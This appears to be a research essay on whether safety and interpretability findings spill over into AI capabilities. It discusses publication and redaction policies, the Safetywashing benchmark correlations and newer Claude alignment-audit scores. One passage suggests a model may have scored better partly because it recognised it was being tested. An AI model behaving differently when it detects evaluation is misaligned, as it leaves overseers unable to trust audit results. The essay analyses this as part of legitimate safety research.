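Keeping findings secret also does less to prevent spillover at a company that trains frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The company's own engineers may still have access to the findings, and they are among the people best able to use them to build a stronger model. Some researchers doubt that an interpretability team can pursue goals very different from its company's. Others answer that such teams choose their own research directions and that any pressure on them is mostly cultural. Either way, a safety team that wants to avoid speeding up AI needs rules about who inside the company can use its findings.

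By late 2026, the companies were telling outsiders more about what their systems could do but still guarding the methods behind them. In November the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other developers move faster.

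This is a publication policy based on spillover. Its obvious drawback is that readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see, though METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and which conclusions depended on it. The policy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Someone worried about a race would redact many of the same lines as someone worried about market share, so readers can't tell much from the redactions about which concern led to them.

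OpenAI and Anthropic then published their models' pretraining losses, which laboratories rarely share. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the losses for the company's models since GPT-3.5. He suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's losses on 4 December. Loss curves are fairly safe to publish because they show how well a model predicts text without revealing how its developers achieved it.

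*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that laboratories wait a set number of days after training a new model that advances the frontier before using it internally for AI research. This would limit a laboratory's own use of what it keeps secret, which secrecy alone does not do, but it covers models and not findings.

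### Can the two effects be measured separately?

Case-by-case review requires an estimate of how much a finding will help safety and how much it will help capabilities. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks researchers can get one by measurement, though he accepts that nobody can separate capabilities from alignment by reasoning about concepts. They can record general performance, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks, alongside a safety measure, such as how well a method detects hidden triggers planted in a model. If the safety measure improves and general performance doesn't, he concludes that the work has helped safety. He also argued that research on making networks transparent had almost no record of helping capabilities, and challenged critics to name one major advance that depended on it.

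H3 is the usual answer to that challenge. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes H3 and Hyena as unlikely to bring powerful AI much closer, but still a reason to worry more about publishing.

Hendrycks and his colleagues later tested a related claim in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), which examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. "Safetywashing" means presenting gains in capabilities as progress on safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

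They first gave each model a single capability score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. The score of model i is

score(i) = Σⱼ B(i, j) w(j)

where B(i, j) is its rescaled result on benchmark j. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, chooses the weights w(j) to capture as much of the variation between models as one number can. This single number captured about 71 per cent of it. The team then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher result always means safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

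| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harming others in text games | −49.9% |
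| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table are at least as closely tied to general ability as a typical capability test. The table includes QuALITY because researchers use it to study how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capabilities, so a company could improve its results on them just by training a larger model.

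The negative figures mean that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic and to know more that could help someone make weapons, so making models more capable doesn't make them safer in every respect. The ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI results also suggest a difference between knowing what is right and doing it, although Ren and colleagues advise against relying on such distinctions without measuring.

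### Designing a better measure

Sometimes a change to the formula is enough to separate the two effects. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared error of a model's stated probabilities, and lower is better. In the simplest case, where a model gives every answer the same confidence c and is right with frequency p, it equals

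(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the calibration error. The second depends only on accuracy, and it shrinks as accuracy rises if the model is right more than half the time.

Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and assigns 60 per cent confidence to each answer. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.24. Another model is right 90 per cent of the time but assigns only 80 per cent confidence. Its calibration is worse, but its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09, or 0.10, which is much better because lower scores are better. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, after reversing its sign so that higher is better. A measure based only on the first term, which reflects calibration, had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent.

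Researchers could in principle avoid the problem by comparing methods only on the same model, where the Brier score can work well. Ren and colleagues think such conventions are too weak, because people drop them once a benchmark becomes popular. They recommend designing the benchmark itself to separate safety from capabilities, and reporting how strongly its scores correlate with capabilities.

### What the correlations leave out

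A correlation between capability and safety scores across models describes a benchmark, not the effect of a particular safety method. Suppose three models have capability scores of 1, 2 and 3 and safety scores of 10, 20 and 30, which is a perfect correlation. If a new method adds 15 points to each safety score and leaves capabilities unchanged, the correlation is still perfect, although the method improved only safety. Conversely, a method that improves scores on a benchmark with zero correlation might also make the model more capable. Ren and colleagues' figures show where to be suspicious of a claim of progress, but they can't show whether a given piece of research improved safety, capabilities or both.

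Measuring spillover requires training the same model with and without the method, then comparing scores for safety and general performance. The studies of recovery examples and alignment pretraining did this, and both found a large gain in safety and a slight loss in general performance. So for a finished method, Hendrycks is largely right that the two effects can be measured separately.

Comparing models' scores before and after a piece of research can miss the spillover from explanations. Olsson and colleagues didn't make any model more capable by describing induction heads, so such a comparison would have shown no spillover. The spillover came later, through other people's designs, and measuring it would require knowing what those people would have built without the paper. The closest thing to such a measurement is Fu and colleagues' comparison of hybrids with and without the H3 layer,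 but it measures the value of the layer rather than the value of the paper that helped inspire it.

The study also left out transparency and hidden triggers, the two examples in Hendrycks's original argument, because neither area had well-established benchmarks. It concludes that alignment theory (reasoning from imagined risks to research problems) is counterproductive, which goes well beyond the evidence. The correlations show that benchmarks such as MT-Bench are poor tests of what alignment theorists worry about, but the theorists could still be right to worry.

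The most capable models in the study were in the same class as Llama-3 70B, and the study predates reasoning models. Ren and colleagues say researchers should recheck the correlations as training methods change.

### Newer measurements

Kaplan's article contains a small test of the same kind on much newer models, which 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes in detail. The test covers four Claude models that went into post-training at about the same time. In Anthropic's automated alignment audit, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Ranking the models from weakest to strongest after pretraining gives the same order.

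Kaplan reads this as preliminary evidence that stronger pretrained models learn more general lessons from alignment training. If so, some work that makes models more capable also makes them easier to align, and it becomes harder to say whether a finding has helped safety or capabilities. But Ren and colleagues warned about measures that improve steadily with capability, as this one does. Fable 5.2 had the highest score for recognising tests, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised this one. There are also only four models, so a random ordering would produce this pattern one time in 24.

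Capabilities have also become harder to measure. Pretraining loss was once a reasonable guide to what a model could do, but reinforcement learning now adds a lot of capability that the loss doesn't reflect. The table uses OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
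|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Loss alone can understate spillover, since by that measure whatever separates o3 from GPT-4o contributed almost nothing. It can also overstate spillover. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as in the years before, but capability measures have not sped up to the same degree. An insight that lowers loss may therefore matter less than it appears to. A fair test of spillover needs several measures of capability, taken after all of the training.

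### Why algorithmic progress raises the stakes

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says the choice of measure matters because Anthropic wants to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. The article also bears directly on publication. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been so fast in recent years that it accounts for most of the growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

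If capabilities came mainly from larger computers, a published insight would matter less, because few organisations could afford to use it at the frontier. The more progress depends on ideas, the more publishing them resembles handing over computing power. Governments can count chips, inspect data centres and restrict exports, but they cannot control a published idea in these ways.

Published findings can change which models are regulated. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for their rules on frontier models. If a model needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and a published finding then cuts that by a fifth, the next equally capable model will need 0.96 × 10²⁶ and fall below the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵.

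Some plans for international control depend on the same assumption. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites one in which publishing algorithmic progress was considered safe because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit it. If frontier models need less computation than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. A reply notes that Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its 2026 models, so the strongest may have used more computation. That weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the computation needed for any given capability keeps falling.

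This argument has two limits. First, Kaplan also says that computing power is perhaps still the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A published insight is therefore most useful to companies that can afford the computing power to test it and combine it with many others. Second, withholding an insight from the public does little to slow a company that already has it.

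The kind of insight also matters. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of each year's public model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes, including new architectures and learning-rate schedules, made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest model used only 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of the legal threshold, and the comparison left out reinforcement learning, so the ratio of these gains may be quite different at the frontier.

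If this is even roughly right, the public debate has concentrated on the smaller source of spillover. H3 and attention sinks were about architecture. Research on inoculation, constitutional documents and alignment pretraining is about how training data shape a model, and companies have more to gain from knowing that. So far this research has mostly changed how models behave rather than how well they perform tasks. A general account of what models learn from different kinds of data would be harder to keep from improving task performance too.

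The time between publishing an explanation and someone building on it may also shrink. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. H3's designers took nine months to turn an explanation into a model. AI agents that can read every new paper and test hundreds of variations might need only days, which would leave a review board very little time to learn from a mistake. The agents might also discover the same things without the paper, in which case withholding it would gain little time.
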